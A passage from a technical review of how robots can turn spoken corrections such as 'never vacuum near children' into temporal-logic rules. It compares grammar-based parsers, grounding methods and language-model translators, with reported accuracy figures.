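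3. It checks that the utterance shares some of its structure with the speaker's previous one. This rules out sentences such as "Wait for me to give you the block", which contains a cue word but revises nothing.
4. It searches back through the dialogue for the instruction to revise and fills in anything the speaker left out. In "actually, use the alpha table", the verb "use" is only a placeholder. The alpha table is a location, so it replaces the location in "pick up the block from the beta table".
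5. It stops the current action, cancels the old goal and plans for the new one.

The robot's next step depends on what it has already changed. If it was only driving towards the wrong table, it can turn round and drive to the right one. If it has moved things, the system compares the current state with the new goal. Changes that fit the new goal can stay, but if any conflict with it, the system adds a goal to undo them, which the robot completes before starting on the new instruction. The method assumes that the robot can undo what it did, and Thierauf and colleagues point out that this fails for a broken object or a message already sent.

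They demonstrated the method on two robots. The first, a wheeled robot with an arm, had to fetch a block from one of two desks. When told "actually, go to the Alpha desk" on its way to the Beta desk, it changed course. In another run, the instructor revised a step while teaching the robot a new routine. The system removed the mistaken step and saved only the correct desk, so the robot would not set off for the wrong desk and turn back each time it ran the routine. In a third run, the instructor changed the desk while the robot was carrying out a routine it had already learned.

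The second robot, an arm beside a conveyor belt, assembled meals. It was preparing meal two (peanut butter, orange juice and grapes) when the operator asked for fries instead of grapes. It had only got as far as the peanut butter, which was in both versions, so it only had to change its plan. In the other run, it had already put a soda on the plate for meal three when the operator asked for meal one, which had no soda, so it took the soda off before adding the peaches, cereal and milk. These were demonstrations without a measured success rate.

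To find out whether people interpret revisions as DIARC does, the researchers surveyed 30 native English speakers online. Each answered 36 questions by clicking on a picture. In one task, they chose a block after reading instructions such as "Grab the square block" followed by "Actually, try the arch one". In another, they chose a tool, and in the third, they clicked where a series of movements would end. DIARC received the same written sentences and a ready-made description of each scene. The participants' choices matched DIARC's in 997 of 1,080 cases (92%).

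Agreement was 95% for blocks, 99% for tools and 97% for movements to a named place. It fell to 79% for relative movements, such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where it is less clear whether the listener should first undo the original move. The overall figure slightly overstates how well the method handles revisions, since at least seven of the questions contained none. The study didn't test speech recognition, because everyone worked from text.

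DIARC revises instructions and action scripts, not temporal-logic norms, but some of its method would carry over. "I meant dogs, not children" replaces one term with another of the same type, so step 4 could turn G¬(v∧c) into G¬(v∧d). "You may if an adult is there" is harder because it adds a condition instead of replacing a term. If the system replaced the old rule with the new sentence, the ban on vacuuming near unattended children would disappear. Step 3 would also need to change, because it compares an utterance with the one just before it, and a parent may be objecting to a rule set weeks ago.

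### What "never do that near children" could refer to

Even when the parent's words are recognised correctly, they leave most of the meaning unspecified. The word "that" doesn't name an action, "near" doesn't give a distance, and "children" may refer to more than the child in the room. Each interpretation of these words leads to a different formula. In the table, n means the robot is making noise, f means it is moving fast, dist is the distance in metres to the nearest child, r means a child is in the same room, and m means that Mia, the child now in the living room, is near.

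| Word | Possible meaning | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| that | vacuuming | G¬(v∧c) | The robot may still play loud music near a child |
| that | making noise | G¬(n∧c) | It may vacuum near a child if it has a quiet mode |
| that | moving fast | G¬(f∧c) | It may vacuum near a child slowly |
| near | within two metres | G¬(v ∧ dist < 2) | It may vacuum three metres from a child |
| near | in the same room | G¬(v∧r) | It must stop even if the child is five metres away |
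| children | the child who is there | G¬(v∧m) | It may vacuum near Mia's friends |
| children | any child | G¬(v∧c) | It must also stop for visitors |

A cautious system might avoid choosing a meaning for "that" and ban all three activities near children. This rule would be much stronger than a ban on any one of them. The four propositions v, n, f and c give 16 combinations at each step and 4,096 three-step traces. Banning one activity near children permits 1,728 of these traces, and banning all three permits 729. The parent might instead object only to vacuuming, noise and speed occurring together near children, in which case the rule should permit 3,375.

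The robot's record of its own actions can narrow down what "that" refers to. If the robot was vacuuming slowly when the parent spoke, "that" is unlikely to mean fast movement. The record is less useful for separating vacuuming from noise. An ordinary vacuum cleaner is always noisy, so both propositions are true at the same steps. If the robot played loud music beside the child on an earlier afternoon and nobody complained, noise is a less likely explanation, although the parent may have been out. When the record doesn't settle what the parent meant, the system has to ask.

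Research on translation into temporal logic has largely avoided the question of what words refer to. *NL2TL* (2023) notes that expressions such as "it" are common in speech, but that most sentences in the five datasets it used contain no pronouns. Some systems do resolve a vague expression from the rest of the instruction. For example, the system in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) works out that "blue one" means a blue sofa. But a parent may call out "never do that" without having said anything beforehand, and the system must then work out what "that" means from the robot's behaviour.

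The meaning of "near" can depend on the meaning of "that". If the parent is worried about a collision, a threshold of two metres may be enough. If the problem is noise, a child asleep in the next room may also count as near. Raising the threshold always strengthens the ban, because dist < 5 is true at every step where dist < 2 is true, and at others. "Fast" needs a threshold too. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which translates sentences into STL, describes a common error in which language models treat a verb of motion as a separate event when the correct formula compares a measured quantity with a threshold. A rule about moving fast should test the robot's speed at every step rather than check for an event called "moving".

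The parent says "children" without specifying which ones, so almost certainly means any child. The proposition c expresses this only if it means "at least one child is near". If the designer has given each child in the household a separate proposition, the translator can ban vacuuming near each of them, but the rule won't protect visiting children.

The rule also depends on the detector that determines c. If the detector misses a toddler behind the sofa, the robot can vacuum beside the child without registering a violation. If it misclassifies a large doll as a child, the robot will stop unnecessarily. Quartey and colleagues name misclassification by the object detector as the main source of error in the part of their system that locates objects, and they treat correcting such errors interactively as out of scope.

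### Choosing from a fixed vocabulary

Many robots have a fixed list of things they can detect and do. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) treats grounding as a choice from such a list, which it calls a system signature. The list contains predicates, such as "deliver", and the constants they apply to, such as "backpack" or "loading dock". Each constant has a type, and each predicate accepts only certain types. "Deliver", for instance, takes an item and a location.

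To see how this works, suppose the vacuuming robot's signature has the predicates *vacuum*, *play_music* and *near*, and that *near* takes a person, who can be *child* or *adult*. Given "never vacuum near children", GinSign would proceed as follows:

1. A small language model marks the phrases that refer to propositions. "Vacuum" becomes prop1 and "near children" becomes prop2.
2. A second model translates the sentence with these placeholders in it, giving G¬(prop1∧prop2).
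3. A third model reads "near children" together with the list of predicates and picks *near*.
4. The program looks up what *near* requires and removes every constant that isn't a person.
5. The third model reads the phrase again, now with the list *child*, *adult*, and picks *child*.

The same model grounds "vacuum" as *vacuum*, which needs no constant, and the final rule is G¬(vacuum ∧ near(child)).

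Choosing the predicate first makes the problem much smaller. English and colleagues tested GinSign on three invented domains, including a warehouse with five predicates, 80 items and two locations. The warehouse has 322 possible complete propositions, but GinSign chooses among the five predicates and then, at most, among the 80 items and two locations. The model compares at most 20 candidates at once, so it divides a longer list into groups and then compares the winners. Because the candidates are part of the input, a designer can give the model a new list without retraining it.

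GinSign chose the right predicate every time in all three domains. For the constants, its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed choices, was 98% on traffic lights, 91% on search and rescue and 94% in the warehouse. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose language model, did better on search and rescue (95%) but worse on traffic lights (87%) and in the warehouse (70%). The warehouse was hard because people's words often differ from the names in the signature. A user might ask for a "bookbag" when the signature contains only *backpack*.

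The value of grounding is clearest for whole formulas. English and colleagues compared GinSign with Lang2LTL, an earlier system that grounds a phrase by finding the most similar entry in a database. Both produced the right logical structure for every test sentence. They differed in how often the propositions inside that structure were right as well:

| Domain | Right structure, both systems | Fully correct, Lang2LTL | Fully correct, GinSign |
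|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 95.0% |

More than half of Lang2LTL's warehouse formulas were wrong, but a test that checked only their structure would have missed this. In the vacuuming example, such a test would accept G¬(play_music ∧ near(adult)) because the formula has the same structure as the parent's rule.

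GinSign is less reliable with unfamiliar vocabulary. English and colleagues trained a single model to choose both predicates and constants, leaving one domain out of its training. Accuracy on that domain stayed at 94% or above, but F1 scores fell to 51–87% for predicates and 61–68% for constants. A model can show this gap when it does well on common labels and badly on rare ones. A home robot's signature would probably be new to the model too, and the tests used written requirements rather than corrections.

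GinSign would still have trouble with "that", because it grounds a phrase from the words in and around it, and "do that" contains nothing to match with *vacuum* or *play_music*. Another component would first have to replace "that" with the name of an action. English and colleagues also limit the method to propositional LTL, and leave numbers, time limits and expressions such as "every child" for future work. GinSign could therefore choose *near*, but someone would have to decide beforehand what distance counts as near.

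### When no existing proposition fits

Suppose the parent says "never do that near the hamster", and the robot's list of things it can be near contains only *child*, *adult* and *dog*. GinSign has no "none of these" option, so it must choose one of the three. If it picks *dog*, the robot will obey a valid formula that doesn't protect the hamster, and a program that checks formulas for consistency wouldn't detect the mistake.

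In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) describe a translator that builds a formula by answering questions with a fixed set of possible answers. It can be right only if the intended formula is among those it can produce. They compare the case where it isn't to a multiple-choice test that leaves out the right answer. A designer can determine in advance which formulas the translator can produce, but can't foresee everything a parent might want to mention.

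One alternative is to make a new proposition from the speaker's words. Schön and colleagues can do this with a template that turns "street 5" into the proposition street_5. For the parent's sentence, a similar template could produce near_hamster. The formula G¬(v ∧ near_hamster) would state the intended rule, but the robot would still need a way to tell when near_hamster is true. If the proposition defaults to false, the robot will never violate the formula, however close it comes to the cage.

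Language models that write their own propositions also make mistakes in wording them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorted the errors in its failed translations. The two most common were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and formulating a proposition badly (29). In another eight cases, the model put a negation inside a proposition. If k means "no child is near", for example, then G(v → k) is a correct version of the parent's ban. But a program that tracks negations to predict whether an edit will loosen or tighten a rule can't detect the one inside k.

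Quartey and colleagues link new propositions to objects in the robot's camera images. A language model first writes an LTL formula using the speaker's own descriptions, then rewrites it with three predicates, *near*, *pick* and *release*. A vision-language model, which matches text to images, searches the robot's pictures for each object described. Spatial relations narrow the matches, so "the whiteboard in front of the toy" identifies one whiteboard among several. The robot needs no prepared list of objects. In tests with 150 instructions in five real environments, the robot succeeded on 79% of those that involved complicated conditions on space and time. Planners that used only a language model, without temporal logic, succeeded on 38%.

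This approach could probably find a hamster cage, but a rule about children is harder because the system locates objects in pictures that the robot took earlier, and children move. To enforce the parent's ban, the robot would have to keep looking for children as it vacuumed. Other corrections don't refer to an object that a camera could pick out. If the parent says "not while I'm on the phone", the robot might need to recognise a conversation by its sound. If it can't, the system can tell the parent that it can't follow the rule or offer one that it can, such as not vacuuming while an adult is in the room.

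## Grammar-based parsers that turn corrections into formulas

After linking "vacuum" to v (the robot is vacuuming) and "near children" to c (a child is near), the system must combine them into a formula. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes restricted English and template matching as the early approaches to this task, and language models as the more recent one. The older work matters for corrections because the closest working precedent, Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot, uses a grammar.

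### Building a formula from word meanings

That robot's parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which consists of a lexicon that gives each word a type and a meaning, and a few rules for combining neighbouring words. A word's type determines what it can combine with. In an example from *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (2012), "Utah" and "Idaho" are noun phrases (NP), and "borders" has the type (S\NP)/NP. The forward slash means that "borders" takes a noun phrase on its right, and the backslash means that it then takes one on its left to form a sentence (S). The grammar therefore accepts "Utah borders Idaho" but not "borders Utah Idaho".

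Whenever two pieces combine, so do their meanings. A lexicon for "never vacuum near children" might look like this, with VP for verb phrase:

| Word | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| never | S/VP | turns an action p into G¬p |
| vacuum | VP | v |
| near | (VP\VP)/NP | takes a thing x, then an action p, and gives p ∧ near(x) |
| children | NP | child |

The parser builds the formula in three steps:

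1. "Near" needs a noun phrase on its right and finds "children". The phrase "near children" has the type VP\VP and turns any action p into p ∧ near(child), which is p∧c.
2. "Near children" needs a verb phrase on its left and finds "vacuum". The result is a longer verb phrase that means v∧c.
3. "Never" needs a verb phrase on its right and finds "vacuum near children". The result is a sentence that means G¬(v∧c).

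The types also rule out a wrong grouping. If the parser combined "never" with "vacuum" first, it would have a complete sentence, G¬v. "Near children" attaches only to a verb phrase, so it would be left over and the parser would have to abandon that attempt. If the lexicon instead classed "never vacuum" as a verb phrase, the parser could build G¬v∧c, which means that the robot never vacuums and a child is near right now.

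Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, built a categorial grammar inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Every translation comes with a record of how the parser interpreted each word and combined the pieces, so an engineer who finds a wrong formula can look up which dictionary entry caused it and change only that entry. Lean also checks that each entry's meaning fits its type. Gordon and Matskevich found that some entries failed this check when they rebuilt part of Dzifcak and colleagues' 2009 translator, which turns robot instructions into temporal logic.

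Type checking can't catch a wrong meaning that has the right type. If somebody defined "never" as F¬p instead of G¬p, every sentence would still parse, but the parent's ban would become F¬(v∧c), which requires only one step without vacuuming near a child. The record would contain the bad definition, but a person would have to read it and notice the error.

The parser also fails on any sentence containing a word that isn't in its lexicon. Gordon and Matskevich tried their parser on ten statements from a textbook on verified programs, after adding the vocabulary it needed. The book had English wording for seven of them. The parser handled four as written, and the researchers reworded the other three, for example by changing "insertion" to "insertion of any natural". Textbooks are more carefully worded than spoken corrections, so more than three in seven spoken corrections would probably need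 rewording.

Gaps in vocabulary are often easy to fill. Gordon and Matskevich cite an experiment with a large English lexicon in which 35% of the unknown words were nouns and another 29% were words formed from nouns, such as adjectives. These words have the simplest types, so adding a noun like "hamster" to the grammar would take one line.

### The shopping robot's logic

In Kasenberg and colleagues' scenario, a user has sent a robot to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The user wants both but has given the robot enough money for only one. The robot could walk out without paying, but it has a rule against that, and this rule outranks the user's wishes.

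The rules are in violation enumeration language (VEL), which is LTL with objects in it. Where LTL would need separate propositions for "holding the glasses" and "holding the watch", VEL has one predicate, holding(o), that applies to any object o. The companion paper by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, gives the robot's two rules in full:

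- ⟨o⟩.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave the shop while holding an unpaid object.
- ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)): leave the shop while holding each object.

The angle brackets mark o as a "costly" variable, so the robot counts the objects for which it breaks the rule. Under the rule about leaving with each object, buying the glasses and leaving without the watch counts as one violation, and leaving with nothing counts as two. Without the count, both cases would break the rule equally, and the robot would have no reason to buy anything.

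The planner supports a large part of VEL, but the language component accepts much less. A formula must consist of a single G or F applied to a conjunction, optionally preceded by "for every" or "for some". The conjunction and any of its parts may be negated, and each predicate can have at most one argument. The parser extends the language component of DIARC, the robot control system that Thierauf and colleagues used for spoken revisions. It turns the sentence into predicates, and another program arranges phrases such as "leave the store while holding something" into a formula.

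The formula G¬(v∧c) fits this fragment, and so does "never vacuum near children or dogs" if the system stores it as two separate bans. "Don't vacuum until an adult is here" doesn't fit because it needs U, and "whenever a child comes in, go back to your charger" doesn't fit because it needs an F inside a G. A rule about carrying a particular object towards a particular person would need a predicate with two arguments.

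### Phrases that edit the rule set

The system decides what kind of edit the user wants from a short list of fixed phrases:

| Phrase | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| you must, should, have to | adds a duty | "You must leave the store" adds F(leave) |
| you mustn't, shouldn't, can't | adds a ban | "You must not leave the store" adds G¬leave |
| you don't have to, can not | removes a duty | "You don't have to leave the store" removes F(leave) |
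| you may, can | removes a ban | "You may leave the store" removes G¬leave |
| suppose, let's say | tries an edit without adopting it | "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store" |
| make it so | adopts the edit just tried | |

In the demonstration, the user tells the robot, "You must not leave the store," after it has bought the glasses and left. The robot answers "Okay" and adds G¬leave. When asked, it lists three rules and says it broke two of them, by leaving without the watch and by leaving the store. Leaving the store counts as a violation, even though the ban did not exist at the time, because the system checks recorded behaviour against the current rules. This suits corrections, since a parent who objects to something the robot did usually means that it was wrong to do it.

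The user then says, "You may leave the store." The system deletes G¬leave, and the robot lists the original two rules again.

In a hypothetical edit, the user says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The system suspends that rule and replans the trip with only the rule against theft. When asked what it would have done, the robot answers that it would have left the store and broken no rules. If the user says "make it so", the system permanently deletes the suspended rule, but the trip that has already happened doesn't change.

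A parent could use this to test a permission before granting it. After "suppose you could vacuum near children", the robot might report that it would have vacuumed the living room at three o'clock, and the parent might remember that the children were alone there then. The answer covers only one afternoon, so it could miss a problem that arises on another day. Each "suppose" also requires a new plan, and *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, a later poster by Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, describes their planner as impractical for nontrivial domains.

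### What the shopping robot cannot do

If a request to remove a norm doesn't exactly match a stored one, the system neither looks for the closest match nor asks which norm the user meant. Kasenberg and colleagues leave both to future work. They also point out that anyone can delete a norm, and suggest limiting deletion to trusted users or making some moral norms permanent. The system gives each new norm priority over the older ones.

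The paper includes demonstration dialogues but no measurement of accuracy, so it's unclear how often the parser would correctly interpret an untrained user's sentences. In the companion paper's study, 89 people rated the robot's answers and found its explanations easier to understand than either a vague reply or a word-for-word rendering of the formulas. That study didn't test the parser, because the researchers assumed the questions had already been parsed correctly.

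The fixed phrases also cause errors when they sound alike. "You can't" adds a ban, "you can" removes one, and "you can not", read as "you are free not to", removes a duty. Many people write "can not" when they mean "cannot". If a parent types "you can not vacuum near children", the system will look for a duty to vacuum near children, find none to remove, and never add the ban.

In speech, "can" and "can't" are the more dangerous pair. *An Introduction to American English Phonetics* explains that in General American, the standard accent of the United States, the words differ mainly in their vowel rather than in the final t. Goodman and Suzuki played 252 recorded sentences to 148 Japanese university students and found that the next sound, the pronunciation of the t and the word's position in the sentence all affected which word the students heard. In *Perception of American English Utterance-Final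 "can" and "can't" by Japanese Listeners*, Ooigawa found that listeners were poor at telling the two apart at the end of an utterance. Both studies tested people listening to a second language, so they don't give an error rate for speech recognisers.

The exact-match rule offers little protection here, because people repeat rules that a robot has broken. Suppose the robot fails to detect a child and vacuums nearby, and the parent says again, "You can't vacuum near children." If the recogniser outputs "can" instead of "can't", the sentence exactly matches the stored ban and the system deletes the ban. In the demonstrations, the robot answers "Okay" to both additions and deletions, so the parent would have to ask for the list of rules to discover the deletion.

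### Testing "you may vacuum near children if an adult is there"

This parent wants the rule G((v∧c) → a), where a means that an adult is present. The fragment has no implication operator, but it can express the equivalent formula G¬(v∧c∧¬a). This formula has the same shape as the rule against theft, with "no adult is present" in place of "I have not bought it", so the shopping robot's language component could represent the exception.

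The failure is in the edit table. "You may" removes a ban, which in this sentence is G¬(v∧c∧a), "never vacuum near children while an adult is present". The rule set contains only the broader G¬(v∧c), so there is no exact match to delete. If the parser dropped the words after "if", it would find a match and delete the whole ban. No phrase in the table replaces one norm with another.

The parent could get the right result with two sentences: "you must not vacuum near children while no adult is present", then "you may vacuum near children". The first adds a narrower ban, which changes nothing while the broader one still applies. The second deletes the broader ban, so the robot may vacuum near children only when an adult is present. In the reverse order, the robot would be free to vacuum beside an unattended child until the parent added the narrower ban. Few parents would think to express a permission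 as a new ban followed by a deletion.

The more recent system in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* also uses a rule-based parser, but it keeps every statement, along with its time, its behaviour and the context in which it applies. It works out what is allowed when the agent is about to act. The parent's two statements concern the same behaviour (vacuuming near children), but the permission applies only when an adult is present. As the parent intended, the later permission overrides the ban in that context and the ban stands in all others.

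The researchers tested the system on 1,536 synthetic dialogues about sharing personal preferences, and it answered correctly in all of them. In one, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids the agent to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the agent declines to answer. The permission is limited to juice but applies to anyone, while the ban covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates. Neither rule falls entirely within the other, so the ban applies where they overlap.

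The perfect score is good evidence for the method of combining statements but weak evidence about how well the system handles language, because the researchers generated the sentences in a constrained form of English and the only action was sharing a preference. The system also treats "you must" as mere permission, so it could not represent a duty to vacuum the living room at some point in the day, which temporal logic can express.

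### Tracing a formula back to a phrase

A parser can also keep a record of which words produced which formula. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) calls this record a generation tree. The user's sentence is at the top, LTL formulas are at the bottom, and the nodes in between describe in plain words how the program divided the sentence.

Their program uses general-purpose software instead of a categorial grammar to label each word's part of speech, work out the sentence's structure, and restore the missing "you" in commands. The program then looks up the verb in VerbNet, a large database of English verbs and the kinds of phrases that go with them, and fills in a ready-made LTL template for that action.

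For "Go to the lounge", the tree records the command "go" and the location "lounge", then the subgoal "visit lounge", and finally the formulas. The formulas use a proposition m for "the robot has visited the lounge". This proposition starts false, becomes true when the robot enters the lounge, and stays true. The goal is GF m.

Prohibitions need their own templates. "Patrol the lounge" becomes GF(lounge), which means the robot must keep returning to the lounge. Negating that formula would still allow any finite number of visits, so a negative command always becomes a rule of the form G¬(…).

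Lignos and colleagues show the tree's value with a hospital robot that has four instructions: don't activate the camera in any restricted area, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall, and always activate the camera. No behaviour satisfies all four. "Any restricted area" expands into a separate ban for each area, and the program finds that only the bans for three hallways contribute to the conflict. It then follows the tree upwards from the conflicting formulas and reports the sentences responsible and the specific part of each. "Avoid the lounge" is among them because the robot could otherwise have gone there, where cameras are allowed. The tree also lets the robot answer "What are you doing?" with the subgoal it is pursuing.

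A generation tree could help identify which part of a formula a correction should change. If the parent says "I meant dogs, not children", the system could find the node for "near children" and replace only the part of the formula below it. It could also compare a later "you may" with the words of the original ban as well as its formula, which would make exact matching less important. Lignos and colleagues tried none of this. Each of their examples involves one fixed set of instructions, and they leave changes during a mission to future work.

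### How often the parser failed

Lignos and colleagues measured how well untrained people could use their parser. Fourteen participants played a search-and-rescue video game in which they typed commands to a robot that could move between rooms and defuse bombs. The researchers told them to talk to the robot naturally and gave no hints about what it understood. Of the 628 commands participants gave, the researchers excluded 69, including typing errors, jokes, commands that the robot could not perform, and repeats of commands that had already failed. The program understood 526 of the remaining 559, or 94%. Counting every excluded command as a failure would lower the figure to 84%.

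These figures are also generous because the researchers used the program's own response to judge whether it had understood a command. A command that produced the wrong formula without an error message would have counted as a success.

The causes of the 33 failures were:

| Cause | Commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word class | 10 | "Rescue" labelled as a noun in "Rescue the hostages" |
| Verb not linked to an action | 9 | "walk" |
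| Shorthand | 7 | "defuse" on its own |
| Wrong sentence structure or verb phrases | 3 | "Turn around" |
| Other | 4 | "it" in "If you see a bomb, defuse it" |

The most common failure occurred because the labelling software was trained mainly on news articles, which contain few commands. More suitable training data should reduce it, and adding "walk" to the list of known actions is easy. Shorthand and pronouns are harder to fix, and both are common in corrections. The parser could not link "it" to a bomb mentioned earlier in the same sentence, so it could not have handled "never do that", where "that" refers to something the robot did. A 94% success rate on commands is therefore weak evidence that the parser could handle corrections such as "not now!"

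The participants coped well with the failures they met, and all fourteen finished every scenario. The program's error messages helped by showing them what to rephrase. For the sentence about the bomb, the program reported that it didn't understand "it", and it told another participant that it didn't know how to walk. Lignos and colleagues contrast this with parsers based on a formal grammar, such as Dzifcak's, which would report only that the sentence had failed to parse.

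The best argument for grammar-based parsers is that a visible failure is easier to recover from than a formula that is wrong but well formed. These parsers also always produce the same formula for a given sentence, so a designer can test the important phrases in advance and fix a faulty entry once for every user. But the entries can still be wrong. Using its table, the shopping robot would misread "you can not" as a release from a duty every time a parent used it to mean a ban.

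The harm from narrow coverage depends on the correction. If the parser rejects a permission, the robot stays too cautious until the parent finds another wording, but if it rejects a ban, the robot can keep vacuuming beside the child in the meantime. A designer could reduce that risk by having the robot pause when it hears a sentence that it can't parse but that contains "no", "never" or "stop".

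## Language models as translators and how often they are wrong

Grammar-based parsers reject any sentence they can't parse, while a language model will return a formula for almost anything a parent says, even "not now!" This makes language models much better suited to everyday speech, but it also makes their mistakes harder to notice. Published accuracy for whole formulas ranges from less than 3% to more than 99%, depending on the sentences, the translator and how researchers scored the answers.

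### The usual pipeline

Many recent translators, including GinSign, separate the things a sentence mentions from its logical structure. Given "never vacuum near children unless an adult is there", such a translator works in four steps:

1. It replaces the phrases that name propositions with placeholders, giving "never prop1 prop2 unless prop3".
2. It translates this skeleton into G((prop1∧prop2) → prop3).
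3. It restores the propositions, giving the exception G((v∧c) → a).
4. A parser checks that the result is a well-formed formula. If it isn't, some systems send the error message back to the model and ask it to try again.

Skeletons look much the same in a home, a warehouse or a spacecraft, so a model trained on one setting is more likely to work in another. But a mistake in the first step carries through to the final formula. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* gives an example in which GPT-4o, asked to insert placeholders, also tidied up the sentence and dropped the word "eventually". Even if every later step worked perfectly, the formula could then lack F.

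The system in that paper, GraFT, avoids the problem by never rewriting the sentence. A small language model, BERT, gives each word the number of the proposition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "asset" and "it" get the same number. On sentences from three datasets, BERT's numbering was 97% to almost 100% correct, compared with 87–96% for GPT-4. When the researchers joined sentences into longer ones with 11 to 15 propositions each, BERT's accuracy stayed at 96% or above, while GPT-4's fell to 70–72%.

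Before large language models, translators relied on grammars, templates or smaller models trained on pairs of sentences and formulas. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) list how several earlier systems did on 36 hard sentences. A template-based system got one right, and a small trained model got two. nl2spec, a 2023 system, has a large model translate fragments of the sentence before the whole. It scored 44%, or 58% with more suitable examples in its prompt, and 86% when users could correct the fragments.

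### Forcing the output to be grammatical

A language model writes a formula one token (a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. GraFT's translation model has about 32,000 tokens, of which at most 20 can come next in a valid formula. A program keeps track of the grammar and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. The probability of choosing a permitted token t is then

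exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over the permitted tokens u.

The output is therefore always grammatical. GraFT also applies the restriction during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens the grammar excludes.

The restriction doesn't help the model choose between two grammatical tokens. Suppose the model has written G((v∧c) and, for the next token, gives ∧ a probability of 0.5, → a probability of 0.3, and ungrammatical tokens the remaining 0.2. Removing the ungrammatical tokens raises ∧ to 0.625 and → to 0.375, but ∧ is still more likely. The parent's exception would become G((v∧c)∧a), which requires the robot to vacuum beside a supervised child at every step.

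Nearly all of a language model's formulas can be grammatical even when many have the wrong meaning. Andresel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on 70 sentences. With a plain prompt, 96% of its formulas were grammatical and 69% had the right meaning. When they put the grammar in the prompt and also restricted the output to it, 97% were grammatical but only 50% had the right meaning. The longer prompt probably caused most of this drop, because even fewer formulas (34%) had the right meaning when the grammar was in the prompt and the output was unrestricted.

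After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT correctly translated more than 99% of the test sentences in each of the three datasets. However, the datasets contain only 39, 142 and 188 distinct formula skeletons, so most of the structures in the test sentences had probably appeared in the training data. When GraFT was trained on two datasets and tested on the third, its accuracy fell to 63%, 41% or 21%, depending on which dataset was left out. A home robot would also receive sentences unlike those in its training data, although accuracy should fall less with a large general-purpose model than with GraFT's small one.

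### Retrieving examples and checking for contradictions

Andresel and colleagues designed LTLGuard for models small enough to run on a local computer, which keeps the sentences private. For each new sentence, it retrieves the most similar example sentences and adds them to the prompt with their formulas. The examples contain placeholders, so LTLGuard matches them by structure rather than subject. The model then writes a formula under grammar restrictions, a parser checks the syntax, and another program checks whether the resulting set of formulas contradicts itself.

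Retrieval helped most. It raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's share of formulas with the right meaning from 27% to 67%. With Qwen2.5-14B, the best version of LTLGuard left the grammar out of the prompt and reached 79%.

The gain depends heavily on which examples are available. LTLGuard scored 75% on the 36 hard sentences when its collection included examples with the same structure as 15 of the test sentences, and 50% without those examples.

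A stored example can also determine how a system interprets an ambiguous phrase. "Whenever a and b do not hold" can mean that neither holds or that at least one does not hold. LTLGuard used the meaning in its stored example, and its translations changed when the researchers changed the stored formula. A home robot could store each correction the parent has confirmed, so that the parent's way of using "unless" would guide later translations. A wrong formula confirmed by accident would also guide them.

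The contradiction check is less reliable as a test of translation. In one trial, the requirements were that every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. LTLGuard mistranslated the ban on granting requests as G(¬request), a ban on making them. The program reported a contradiction, but the correct translation would have been contradictory too, so a person would still have had to read the formulas to find the mistake.

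The check is more informative when the rule set should be consistent. If the robot must vacuum at some point (Fv) and a model mistranslates "never vacuum near children" as G¬v ("never vacuum"), the two formulas contradict each other, so the program would catch the error. It wouldn't catch the mistranslation G¬(v∧d), which bans vacuuming near dogs, because the robot can obey that ban and still vacuum.

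### Building the formula as a tree

Models often identify all the parts of a requirement but combine them wrongly. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured this on 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems, one that finds the Sun and one that controls propulsion. When asked directly for formulas, GPT-4o included 98.5% of the expected propositions, but only 49 of its formulas (44%) were correct.

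Their system, Req2LTL, has the model produce a tree instead of a formula. The model starts with the outermost part of the requirement, such as "always" or an operating mode, and uses "always" if there isn't one. It then splits the rest at words such as "eventually", "and" and "if" until each piece is a single proposition. For the parent's exception, the tree would have "always" at the top and "implies" below it. One branch of "implies" would join "vacuuming" and "child near" with "and", and the other would contain "adult present". A conventional program then checks that every operator has the right number of branches and writes out the formula.

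With this method, GPT-4o got 88% of the aerospace requirements right, compared with 55–65% for three earlier prompting methods that used the same model. DeepSeek-V3 reached 87%. Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered:

| Version of Req2LTL, using GPT-4o | Correct formulas | Grammatical formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 100% |
| No tree | 65.2% | 98.2% |
| Tree built in a single prompt | 58.9% | 94.6% |
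| No check of the tree | 84.8% | 90.2% |

Asking for the whole tree at once gave worse results than using no tree, so the benefit comes from building it in stages. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining 13 errors to ambiguity or missing context. One requirement was that an action happen "as soon as possible". The model translated this with F (eventually), while the experts used X (next).

The aerospace requirements averaged 44 tokens, and 63% of them had at least two levels of nesting. Most corrections are shorter, so a tree may help less with a simple ban than with a rule that has several exceptions. On an academic benchmark with an average length of 15 tokens, Req2LTL was about as accurate as NL2TL, an earlier method.

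### Choosing a success rate in advance

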